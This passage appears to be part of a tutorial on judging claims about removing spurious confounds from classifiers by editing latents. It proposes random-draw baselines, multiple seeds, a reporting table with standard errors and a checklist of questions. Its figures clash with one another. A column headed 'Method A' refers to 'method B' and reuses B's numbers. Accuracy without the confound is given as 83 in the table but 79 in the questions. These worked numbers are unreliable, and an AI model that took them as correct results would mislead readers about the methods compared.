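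5. **More random draws and seeds.** The team needs the individual scores of at least 19 random draws, not just an average. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) has a good design for each draw, running matched latents on the same prompts and seeds as the real edit, but its three sets are too few for a p-value below 0.25. The team should also train the original classifier from several seeds and repeat both edits each time.
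6. **Another confound.** *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that only some methods have consistently high worst-group accuracy across datasets. A result on badges alone says little about length or politeness.

For the paired tests, *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that works from a table with one row per test item.

### A reporting table

Miller suggests reporting the number of test items and the standard error beside every score, along with paired differences and their 95 percent intervals. The table below applies this advice to removal methods. The middle column shows the entries for method A, including gaps readers should know about, and the last column is for the method under test.

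| Quantity | Method A | Method under test |
|---|---|---|
| Units edited and type of edit | 20 latents, set to zero | |
| Labels used for choosing and tuning | same as method B | |
| Training seeds | 1 | |
| Accuracy in each group, with group size | 86, 88, 78, 76 (500 each) | |
| Balanced mean: original, edited, confound deleted | 70.5, 82, 86 | |
| Recovered fraction, with the oracle used | 0.74, retrained with badges deleted | |
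| Worst group, with standard error | 76 (1.9) | |
| Matching minus conflicting half, with sign | +10 | |
| Share of answers that flip with the confound | at least 10%, exact share not recorded | |
| Accuracy without the confound: original, edited | 84, 83 | |
| Difference between those two, with 95% interval | −1 (−3.3 to +1.3), unpaired | |
| Matched random edits: number, average and range | almost no change, number and range not recorded | |
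| Other abilities tested | none | |

### Questions for judging a published claim

- Did the researchers try deleting the confound? Here, deletion reaches 86 percent and both edits stop at 82.
- Was the reference classifier retrained when the edited one wasn't? Using the original classifier without badges as the reference raises the recovered fraction from 0.74 to 0.85.
- How much did each method change? With 20 units instead of 200, B's recovered fraction drops from 0.74 to 0.29.
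- What did random edits of the same size do? They account for 1 point of B's 11.5-point gain, but they cause a loss of 4 points on badge-free answers, where B loses 5.
- How accurate is the edited model when the confound is absent? B falls from 84 to 79 percent.
- Are all the group accuracies there? Two balanced means of 82 hide worst groups of 76 and 81.
- Is the winning margin larger than its error? B's 5-point lead in the worst group has an unpaired standard error of 2.6.
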